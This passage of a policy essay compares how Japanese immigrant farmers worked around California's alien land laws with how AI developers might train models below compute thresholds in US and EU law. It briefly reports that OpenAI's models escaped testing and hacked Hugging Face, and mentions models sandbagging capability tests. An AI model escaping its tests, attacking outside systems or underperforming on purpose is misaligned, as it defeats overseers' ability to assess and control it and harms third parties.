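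He also quotes letters from Masakazu Iwata, a historian whose father farmed in southern California. Iwata recalled that in the 1920s his father may have needed a white friend, a San Fernando banker named Walker, to sign lease papers for him. By the later 1920s and the 1930s, his father got land "simply on an oral promise". These are one man's memories from half a century earlier, and Iwata said only that enforcement was "possibly" lax in his area. But they show how a family could keep farming after the courts had closed off the contracts lawyers had devised.

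Landlords had reason to cooperate because Japanese tenants paid higher rents. A landlord who leased land to them after 1920 risked a forced sale, but lawsuits were so rare that the extra rent could easily seem worth the risk.

From June 1923 the law forbade aliens ineligible for citizenship to use or cultivate farmland. A farmer who rented on an oral promise, or whose banker signed the lease for him, was therefore breaking the law. The amendments had removed most of the lawful ways around the 1913 act, and some farmers turned from lawful avoidance to illegal evasion.

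Suzuki reaches a different conclusion using census data. He finds that Japanese American farming declined over both the short and the long run after 1920. He concludes that the new law hurt Japanese farmers and that the farm slump, which began at about the same time, cannot fully explain the decline.

Higgs shows that the state rarely took land, and Suzuki shows that farming shrank. These findings are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because a law can have a large effect with few prosecutions if people fear it, and some farmers clearly did. Two accounts describe effects that would not appear in a count of escheat cases. Yo Yamashita, who is quoted in *Alien Land Laws*, put his land in his son's name, and the lawyer's fee left him "in dire distress". Whenever white strangers visited, he feared that they had come to investigate the farm. Riishi Satow and his brother saw no future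 for themselves in California and decided to go to Oregon.

For that reason the 16 cases are weak evidence that the law was harmless. The census decline is more direct evidence, and it favors Suzuki's view that the law did some damage, though it is harder to say how much. In figures that Higgs cites, the number of Japanese aliens living in rural areas fell from 18,479 in 1920 to 8,915 in 1940. But Congress ended immigration from Japan in 1924, so nobody replaced those who died or went home. Others moved to cities, and the urban Japanese population of Los Angeles County rose from 12,698 to 23,438 during the 1920s, according to *Urban Japanese Counties with Cities of 25,000 and up in 1930*. The immigrants' children were also growing up, and as citizens they could farm in their own right, so some of the land that aliens gave up stayed in the family.

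### Costs that acreage does not measure

The 1913 act could leave farmers worse off even if they kept the same acreage. Fruit trees and vines take years to bear, and tenants could not be sure of keeping their land for more than three years. Vegetables, beans and sugar beets earn back the cost of planting within a season or so. The act gave tenants a reason to plant annual crops even where an orchard would have earned more in the long run.

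The crop figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. In Los Angeles County in 1920, vegetables covered more than 60 percent of the land that Japanese farmers rented or owned outside the cities, beets about 15 percent, and hay and grain 8 percent. These numbers come from a study by the sociologist Burnight, which the Homestead Museum's *Shall We Allow the Narrow Minded Race Prejudice to Be Paramount* (2022) summarizes. Statewide, grapes, fruit and nuts fell from 39 percent of Japanese-farmed land in 1909 to 24 percent in 1919, based on acreage figures from the California State Board of Control.

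Other things changed over those ten years too. Japanese farmers had pioneered commercial rice growing in the state, and by 1919 they had 24,000 acres of it, plus 41,500 acres of beans. They also had about 68,000 more acres of vines and trees than in 1909, so they had not abandoned long-lived crops. Some of that planting was for the landowners' benefit. Two county horticultural commissioners told the board that Japanese farmers got leases by clearing land and developing orchards for the owner.

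Tenants who wanted more than three years of security had to trust a friend or relative. Minohara describes how a farmer would sign one lease and the friend or relative would sign a second lease on the same land, to begin when the first ran out. The farmer then carried on under that person's name, but had no legal remedy if that person backed out. Minohara therefore thinks it wrong to say that the 1913 act had no impact on Japanese farmers' livelihoods, even though they found ways around it.

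The effects may have reached beyond farming. *Lessons from California's Historical Alien Land Law* finds that Asian residents were far less likely to own homes between 1910 and 1940 than members of other major racial and ethnic groups. In 1940 they were several times less likely than white residents to own one, after adjustment for income, birthplace and other factors. The study attributes this directly to the land law. That may be too strong for Japanese immigrants, because the 1911 treaty let them own houses until it ended on January 26, 1940. Discrimination by sellers and lenders could also have caused part of the gap.

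### Later amendments

The amendments after 1923 focused more on the state's difficulty in winning cases than on new kinds of land deal. The initiative's presumption of intent had already made cases easier for the state to win, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that presumption in *Cockrill v. California* in 1925.

The legislature went further in 1927 with sections 9a and 9b, which covered cases where a person's citizenship was disputed. According to Higgs, they placed the burden of proof on the person accused of being an ineligible alien. Prosecutors must normally prove every part of a crime, including ineligibility in these cases. But ineligibility could be hard to prove against someone with no American birth record, so the legislature required the accused to disprove it. According to the Supreme Court of California's decision in *People v. Oyama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed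 a conviction under this scheme in *Morrison v. California* (1934) and declared section 9a unconstitutional.

California amended its land law twice more during the Second World War, after the federal government had removed Japanese families from the coast in 1942. With the first change, in 1943, the state came close to accepting the *Yano* ruling on guardians. An ineligible parent could now serve as guardian of a child's land but could not benefit from it directly or indirectly. The guardian had to report all income and spending to the court every year and send a copy to the district attorney, and could be fined or jailed for failing to.

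The second, in 1945, stated that escheat cases had no time limit. The legislature declared that this had always been the law, and the state supreme court agreed. The amendment settled that the state could sue over a purchase made ten or twenty years earlier, by which time the family might have lost its papers or witnesses.

The amendments did not stop families from putting land in a child's name. California courts followed *Yano* again in 1932 and 1937, according to Higgs. The annual reports that the 1920 law required from trustees and guardians show how openly families used the method. The state's surviving reports, which run from 1921 to 1949 according to the Online Archive of California, name the trustees and children and describe the land. Some families combined ownership by children with a corporation. A farmer from Cortez, in the San Joaquin Valley, recalled in *Alien Land Laws* that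 on a lawyer's advice each family formed a corporation, the children held the stock, and the parents worked for them.

### How the law ended

The Oyama family's farm became the test of whether California could take land from a citizen child. In 1944, two years after the government forced the family to leave, the state sued for the six acres that Kajiro Oyama had bought in his son Fred's name in 1934. It also sued for a smaller parcel that Fred had acquired for $1,500 in 1937, in a sale that a San Diego County court confirmed.

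The only witness at the trial was a man named Kurfurst, who had rented the land after the removal. He said that the farm belonged to Fred and that Fred's father, Kajiro Oyama, ran the boy's business. The county court had also treated the farm as Fred's for years, twice letting Kajiro mortgage the land as Fred's guardian. But Kajiro had never filed the annual reports and did not testify, and the presumption counted against him. The trial court found that putting the land in Fred's name was a subterfuge.

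On October 31, 1946, the Supreme Court of California upheld the seizure. It reasoned that the land had passed to the state at each purchase, so Fred had never owned it: "Property which the citizen never had he could not lose." The court had ruled the other way in *Yano*, but section 9 did not apply to that earlier purchase. Justice Traynor agreed with the result only because the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier rulings bound him until that court reexamined them.

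Five days later, Californians voted down Proposition 15, which would have validated the legislature's amendments to the 1920 initiative. Three quarters of voters had approved that initiative 26 years earlier. The defeat left the act and its amendments in force, but it was a clear sign that the public no longer wanted to strengthen them.

In January 1948 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Oyama judgment, six to three. It held that the presumption discriminated against Fred, a citizen, because of his father's ancestry. A child whose father came from England or Russia did not have to overcome it. California argued that it needed the presumption to prevent evasion. The majority answered that even if the ban on alien ownership was valid, there could still be a "constitutional limit to the means" of enforcing it. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought this illogical because a state that could forbid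 ownership should also be able to stop people from getting around the ban. Four of the six justices in the majority avoided his objection by saying the ban itself was unconstitutional.

Sei Fujii, a Japanese immigrant, bought land in California later that year, and a trial court declared it forfeit. The Supreme Court of California reversed that judgment in *Sei Fujii v. State of California* on April 17, 1952. Fujii argued first that the land law conflicted with the United Nations Charter. The court rejected this argument because the charter's human rights clauses stated goals for governments and did not create rights that a person could enforce in court without further legislation.

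His second argument, under the Fourteenth Amendment, succeeded. The state replied that the U.S. Supreme Court had settled the matter in 1923, when it upheld the act in *Porterfield*, *O'Brien* and *Frick*. The Supreme Court of California found that later decisions had undermined those cases. These included *Oyama* and another 1948 decision, which struck down a California law that denied commercial fishing licenses to ineligible aliens. Oregon's highest court had already relied on both to strike down that state's land law in 1949.

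The court then found that the land law used eligibility for citizenship as a proxy and that "in fact it classifies on the basis of race or nationality", because federal law made eligibility depend on race. A racial classification had to survive the "most rigid scrutiny", and this one did not. In 1923 the U.S. Supreme Court had treated the link to federal naturalization law as a reasonable basis for the state's rule, but by 1952 that link was the main evidence against it.

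Because the law applied to immigrants who were ineligible for citizenship, changes in eligibility also changed whom it covered several times without any action by California. Leonard's *Punjabi Farmers and California's Alien Land Law* explains that the law began to apply to farmers from India in 1923, and many of those in the Imperial Valley had to find their own ways to keep farming. Congress made Chinese immigrants eligible for citizenship in 1943, so the law no longer applied to them. In 1952 it ended the bar on naturalization for Japanese immigrants too, so the law would have stopped covering the people it was written to exclude even if Fujii had lost.

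California had begun to reverse itself before the *Fujii* decision, paying reparations in 1951, and voters repealed the act in 1956.

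## The case that developers will engineer around a compute threshold

Those who expect developers to avoid compute thresholds argue that lawmakers count arithmetic as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, and that a developer above the threshold has duties that one below it does not. If developers can get nearly the same model by putting effort into something the law does not count, the argument goes, someone eventually will. Farmers and landlords did something similar in 1921, when they replaced leases with cropping contracts.

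### The first critics

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Hooker (2024) concluded that thresholds as then written were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The two main thresholds at the time were the European Union's, at 10^25 operations, and a reporting threshold of 10^26 in an American executive order that the Trump administration revoked in January 2025.

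Part of Hooker's complaint is that compute is a poor proxy, because small models kept overtaking much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. Parameter counts exaggerate the gap in compute, since Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Llama still took only about a fifth of the compute. Meta didn't make the model small to escape a law, so this is evidence of drift rather than avoidance.

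Hooker also objects that the rules did not specify how to count operations, which left "many loopholes that are easy to exploit", and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The best example is the executive order's much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A developer could keep such data just under half of the total, and the general threshold, a thousand times higher, would apply instead. The lawyers who put 51 percent of a farming company's stock in a trustee's name used the same kind of cutoff. Hooker points to Galactica, a science model with biological abilities that probably fell outside the lower threshold. But Galactica came out in 2022, a year before the order, so it shows that the gap existed but not that anyone had used it.

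Two months after Hooker's essay, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

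Newsom's objection supports the claim that compute is a weak proxy, but he did not predict that developers would shrink their models to escape the bill. His objection would hold even if every developer ignored the threshold when planning a model. He also did not reject compute thresholds for good. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 and which Pho (2026) describes as narrower in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. By November 2026 his office was announcing next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

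*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) focuses on how developers could avoid thresholds. It quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who wrote in 2024 that the European threshold encourages providers to "optimize models to fall under the threshold" without necessarily making them less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos want to repair thresholds rather than abolish them, which makes their list of weaknesses more persuasive. But they describe what developers could do, and most of their evidence comes from research on saving compute, not from how companies have acted when facing a rule.

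### What staying below the line is worth

A developer's incentive to avoid a threshold depends on the obligations that come with crossing it. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The later state laws center on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European rules require more, including model evaluations, work to reduce risks and adequate cybersecurity.

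Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for a training run of 10^26 operations. Writing and publishing a safety framework costs far less. A company would be foolish to accept a noticeably worse model to avoid the paperwork, though it might shorten a run that would otherwise end slightly over the threshold.

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a similar distinction in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He thought a threshold was fine for the executive order's modest purpose of making a few large laboratories talk to the government. For any rule that imposes real costs on developers, he expected thresholds to be "probably ineffective". If he is right, developers have had little reason to avoid the state laws' thresholds so far because the duties are light, and heavier duties would give them more reason to do so.

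The burden also varies by company. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued in November 2026 that a proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs could impose costs on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If so, the company most likely to avoid the threshold is one that is approaching it for the first time and has no compliance staff. A large laboratory that already has a covered model gains much less by keeping its next model below the threshold.

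Some large laboratories have asked for more regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that mainly wanted to stay outside the law would be unlikely to ask for this. OpenAI may also have had a competitive motive, because a company that expects to be covered has reason to want its rivals covered too. Whatever the motive, the case for avoidance cannot assume that every developer wants to stay below the threshold.

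### More post-training

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The second, post-training, includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. These are some of the abilities that worry lawmakers.

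Suppose a developer plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and pretrains it on 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

After pretraining, the model is 4 percent below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The developer then spends another 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26. If the law counts both stages, this is now a frontier model, but if it counts only pretraining, the developer can keep improving the model indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

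Under SB 1047, a developer might have avoided the threshold by stopping pretraining just short of 10^26 operations and continuing the training as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos call this "disguised model retraining". As they read the bill, fine-tuning counted only if the model was already above 10^26 before the fine-tuning began. This would not work in California today, because SB 53 counts both pretraining and fine-tuning.

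They proposed that regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because most fine-tuning is trivial. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. The 15 percent figure comes from published data on pretraining, in which about 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they could distinguish from noise.

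In the example, reinforcement learning uses 10.4 percent as much compute as pretraining. That is below the proposed patch's 15 percent cutoff, so it would not be counted and the model would stay under the threshold. Developers could plan around this second cutoff too. The 15 percent figure is also based on the assumption that an operation used for post-training adds about as much capability as one used for pretraining, which can be badly wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the compute used for pretraining.

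Developers had good reason to do more post-training regardless of the law. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it examined as over the two years before. The change came around April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing does not prove that the new methods caused the acceleration, but a company that saw its competitors improving this quickly would have copied them even without a compute threshold to avoid.

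### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has a large model, called the teacher, respond to many prompts, often with its reasoning written out. The developer then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce those responses. Good worked answers are more useful to learn from than ordinary web text, so the student can reach a given level of ability with less computation than training from scratch would take.

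Pistillo and Villalobos plot one set of results in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. They also list distilled models up to about ten times smaller than the models they learned from. Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings. The results show that savings can be large, but not how large they would be for a model trained with close to 10^26 operations.

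Suppose the developer uses the finished model in the example, which took 1.06 × 10^26 operations to train, to generate 5 trillion tokens of training material for a student model. Generating text requires only the forward pass, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 4 × 10^24 operations. The developer adds 15 trillion tokens from other sources and trains the student, which has 100 billion active parameters, on all 20 trillion.

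| What the law counts | Operations added | Running total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The teacher's work in writing the material | 4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No |
| The teacher's own training | 1.06 × 10^26 | 1.22 × 10^26 | Yes |

The student qualifies as a frontier model only if the compute used to train the teacher, shown in the last row, counts toward the student's total. Without it, the student is far below the threshold.

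If the law counted the teacher's compute, each of its students would inherit more than 10^26 operations and be classed as a frontier model. One teacher can have hundreds of students, and some may be small enough to run on a phone and much too weak to be dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to tenfold when a developer reuses a model. A multiplier of ten would raise this student's count from 1.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, just over the threshold, while a multiplier of eight would leave it under, and nobody has measurements good enough to choose between the two.

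Training this student alone exceeds Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations, but training a smaller one might not. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, considers a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but takes fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Fenwick doubts that this strategy would succeed, because European regulators can also judge a model's capability directly, for example by benchmarks.

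A company that trained its own teacher has already crossed the threshold, so distillation does not free it from duties over that model. Keeping the teacher in-house may not help either, since Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European act may still cover models a company never releases. Distillation is more useful for avoidance when the teacher belongs to somebody else, because the company that trains the student may never have run a computation near the threshold.

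But distillation is much older than the laws. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015, nine years before the EU adopted the AI Act, and companies use it because small models are cheaper to run and answer faster. The small "student" model is usually less capable than the "teacher" it learns from. There are exceptions, such as kickstarting, a related technique in which the student also learns from its own practice and can overtake its teacher. Still, a developer generally cannot build the world's most capable model by distilling another.

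Hooker's argument hardly depends on the developer's motive, because a dangerous student model below the threshold escapes scrutiny whether the developer distilled it to avoid the law or to save electricity. Motive matters more to a legislature that wants to forbid avoidance. Under the 1920 initiative, California courts could often infer intent to avoid the law because a farmer had little other reason to put a farm in a two-year-old's name. A company that distills a model can nearly always point to a sound business reason, so its intent is harder to infer.

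### More computation for each answer

Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to users. A developer can improve the responses by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it attempt the same problem a hundred times and picking the best attempt. The developer can also put the model inside a program that lets it search the web, run code and check its own work. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so they add nothing to training compute. Hooker cites an estimate that a subset of them improves performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.

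Ansari regards using more inference compute as different in kind from the other ways around a threshold, because it needs no extra training. A capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that gets many attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos roughly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual typically reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. In mathematics and coding, the reduction can reach a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but this takes disproportionately more inference, 100,000 to a million times the usual amount.

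This is a poor trade-off for a popular product. Suppose the developer replaces the 400-billion-parameter model with one a tenth of the size, trained on a tenth as much text. Pretraining then takes 9.6 × 10^23 operations, a hundredth as many. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations on the large model and 8 × 10^13 on the small one. If the small model needs 100 to 1,000 times its usual computation to match the large model, each answer takes 10 to 100 times as much computation as the large model's. After between 1 billion and 13 billion answers, the extra computation equals the amount saved on training. A service with hundreds of millions of users could give that many answers within weeks.

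Someone who needs only a few answers would use much less compute. Ten thousand answers at the highest rate would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a thousandth of what it took to train the small model. A person looking for a way to break into a power company's network might need fewer than ten thousand. Extra inference therefore takes a lot of compute when a company uses it to keep its main product below a threshold, but little when someone uses it to get dangerous work out of a model that the law does not cover. It can replace training only up to a point, because a model cannot pick out its best attempt at a problem without a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Software is one area where attempts are often easy to check.

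Companies again had commercial reasons for this shift. Ball saw OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as a challenge to compute thresholds, but OpenAI did not need a legal motive to build it because it could charge customers for better answers. This shift probably weakens the thresholds more than any other move away from training compute, and it is also the hardest to call avoidance.

### Building on another developer's model

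Some developers publish a model's parameters, also called its weights, for anyone to download. Another company can then continue the training. Suppose the first company used 6 × 10^25 operations and the second adds 5 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company used 10^26. If the law counts only the operations each developer performed itself, the finished model does not count as a frontier model.

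The second company can also enlarge the model it downloads. In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which keeps much of what the original had learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. With a 76 percent saving, a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations takes 7.2 × 10^25 and falls below the threshold, unless the law also counts the compute used to train the original.

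The total compute used to train a model can be hard to add up. Hooker notes that developers often release models between stages of training, so several companies may have trained the same model, and the last may not know how much compute the earlier ones used. Some never publish the figure. A law that holds the last company responsible for the total may therefore require a number that the company cannot find out.

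Companies save money by using free weights whether or not there is a threshold, and many of them could never afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. The disadvantage is that all their competitors can download the same model. A company close to 10^26 operations that wanted a lead over its rivals would therefore have good reason to train its own.

### Dividing the work between companies

A developer might instead split the work between legal entities. In the running example, one company could pretrain the model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and transfer it to an affiliate, which would do the 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. If each company reports only its own work, both are below the threshold.

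Training spread "across reporting boundaries" is not among Pistillo and Villalobos's four techniques, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions it along with distillation and fine-tuning. The paper also observes that regulators rely on the compute figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. Outright concealment would be evasion. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), any training threshold works only if training requires large, monitored computing clusters.

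Splitting a run between affiliates differs from the other methods because it has no technical benefit. Distillation produces a cheaper model, and extra reinforcement learning produces a better one. Two affiliates that divide a training run get the same model at the same cost, plus some legal fees. Companies do set up subsidiaries for tax, liability and investment reasons, so the structure alone is weak evidence of avoidance. But a division that followed the threshold exactly would be hard to explain as anything else, and a legislature could respond by combining the compute of companies under common control. California did something similar in 1920, when it began counting a farming company's shares by who had paid for them.

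## The case for keeping a compute threshold and revising it

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept that the number is crude and will go out of date. They think it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that officials should expect to change it. On this view, an amendment is routine upkeep, like adjusting a tax band for inflation, rather than a sign that the rule has failed. This defense works for a given law only if that law lets someone change the number in time.

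### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the first full case for this view in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They propose that regulators first use training compute to set aside the many models that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Developers of the few remaining models would then test what they can do, and the results would decide which safeguards the models need. Heim and Koessler compare this to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, in which the agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the risk in detail.

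A first filter has to work early and be easy to apply. Companies already estimate compute to budget for large training runs, so a regulator can use it to require precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, when test results would come too late. Companies that rent out computing power could also confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly affects developers who can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, using what they call an optimistic rental price.

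Heim and Koessler also think a compute threshold is hard to avoid. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. Under a capability threshold, a company could instead make its model do badly on the test, known as sandbagging, without losing any capability. They concede that better methods steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they call this natural progress, not circumvention, and they expect a fixed threshold to become outdated more than they expect developers to avoid it.

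The argument is convincing when a developer only cuts a training run short. It is weaker for distillation or heavy reinforcement learning, because it depends on the training method staying the same. Heim and Koessler also wrote before OpenAI released o1, when developers had fewer ways to increase capability outside pretraining.

Their advice on duties has held up better. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter and more reversible duties, and that a developer who shows that a model is harmless should be able to drop the precautions. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives a practical reason to agree, which is that developers would have "a strong incentive" to find creative ways of counting compute if strict duties depended on it.

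American states have adopted compute thresholds more fully than the testing that is supposed to follow them. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but developers take part voluntarily, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. In California, a developer above the threshold mostly assesses its own model and publishes how it does so.

### What to count and which way to move the number

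Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The research linking compute to performance covered pretraining alone. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting compute for every version would be a heavy burden. They suggested that regulators could instead set the threshold about ten times lower, as a safety margin for later improvements.

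This part of their case is weaker now because developers rely so much on reinforcement learning. Lawmakers in Brussels and Sacramento both chose to count it toward their thresholds. But the worry about burden was sound, and any law that counts post-training needs some way to exclude trivial changes.

Revising the threshold would not be routine, because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. After 2.1 years, a regulator who wanted to keep covering the same capabilities would have to lower a threshold of 10^26 to about 2.3 × 10^25. But a run of that size would then cost about $8 million, compared with the original $70 million, so the rule would reach developers who spend roughly an eighth as much.

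A regulator who cared most about sparing small developers would keep the threshold where it is or raise it. Heim and Koessler think raising it would also make sense if testing showed that models just above the threshold were harmless, or if society became better at withstanding attacks. They therefore treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall.

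A threshold could also adjust automatically, for example by being set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. That would avoid waiting for new legislation, but one company's decision could then change everyone else's duties. If somebody trained a model with twenty times the previous record, the threshold would rise to twice that record. The law would no longer cover the previous record holder, although its model would be no less dangerous than before.

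### The California report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a study of AI policy in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the same conclusion as Heim and Koessler, but with much less enthusiasm. Heim and Koessler called compute thresholds the best tool available for finding risky models. Bommasani and colleagues write that such thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an initial filter, and that regulators should not use them alone.

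The change came partly because developers were moving computation from training to inference, and because distillation and large-scale synthetic data (training material written by other models) had made training compute harder to count. A public draft drew more than 60 responses, which may also have contributed. Some respondents defended compute thresholds and others wanted a firmer rejection, but many agreed that a threshold could not stay fixed. The final version criticizes reliance on compute alone more strongly than the draft did.

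Bommasani and colleagues suggest judging any threshold by how early a developer can know that it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders would need a way to monitor the machines to check it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, as they did under an earlier AI rule in New York. They also advise against general measures of company size, such as head count, because some leading AI developers employ few people.

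Their main recommendation is that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as the number. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its compute threshold from 2027, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. But critics objected that the state could not add other measures as the technology developed, according to a review of state bills by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. They feared that the bill would eventually cover routine models while missing small, efficient and dangerous ones.

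### Europe's presumption and the powers around it

The EU's AI Act comes closest to what these writers recommend. A developer whose model passes or will pass 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can argue at the same time that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. This rebuttable presumption lets the Commission exempt a harmless model that passes the threshold.

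The Commission can also correct it in the other direction, by designating a model below the threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the act lists what the Commission should consider, including the size of the model and its training data, benchmark results, energy use and number of users. The annex treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact on the market.

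This makes it risky to train a model to just under 10^25 to avoid the act. But Heim and Koessler point out that the act does not define the "equivalent" capabilities or impact that justify designation. An honest developer below the threshold is therefore less certain of its duties than it would be under a fixed cutoff. Europe has given up some clarity to make avoidance harder.

The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, which it adopts under powers the legislature has given it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. This is much faster than passing a new law. The Commission can use the same power to add benchmarks and other indicators, which would supplement the compute threshold as Bommasani and colleagues advise.

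The act gives mixed guidance on whether to raise or lower the threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler infer that the threshold should move as those models improve, which would normally mean raising it. But the act also directs the Commission to take account of algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower it. The act mentions more efficient hardware as well, but Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation changes who can afford a large training run without making the resulting model more dangerous.

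### How Europe counts

The European threshold applies to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. Under Recital 111, part of the act's explanatory preamble, this includes compute used for pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission's 2025 guidelines follow this approach. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by stopping pretraining early and using the remaining compute for reinforcement learning.

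Counting the operations used to generate synthetic data also deals with part of the distillation problem. The teacher in the earlier example used 4 × 10^24 operations to write 5 trillion tokens of training material. Training a student with 60 billion active parameters on that material and 15 trillion other tokens takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold. Adding the teacher's operations brings the total to 1.12 × 10^25, which is above it.

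The recital does not mention the compute used to train the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos also find the act unclear about reused models when the starting model was below the threshold. Computation after deployment does not count toward the threshold, and the power to designate models is the only protection in that case.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes its legal provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. In the earlier example, a second company added 5 × 10^25 operations to a downloaded model that had taken 6 × 10^25 to train. That is 83 percent of the original compute, so it would have to comply.

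The rule keeps thousands of small fine-tuning projects out of the law, sparing them the burden that worried Heim and Koessler. It also addresses Hooker's objection that the last company to train a model may not know how much compute the earlier ones used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

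But the allowance grows with the original model. A company could add 1.5 × 10^25 operations to that downloaded model without becoming its provider, because this is only a quarter of the original compute. The same amount used to train a new model would put it above the European threshold. The first developer has its own duties for the original model, but it may know nothing about what the second company has added. The one-third figure is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could still consider whether the change was significant.

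### California's count and yearly review

SB 53 closes the post-training gap by defining a frontier model's compute to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The drafters knew of this gap from SB 1047 and dealt with it before the new law took effect. California's legislators did not show similar foresight about renewed leases when they passed the 1913 land law.

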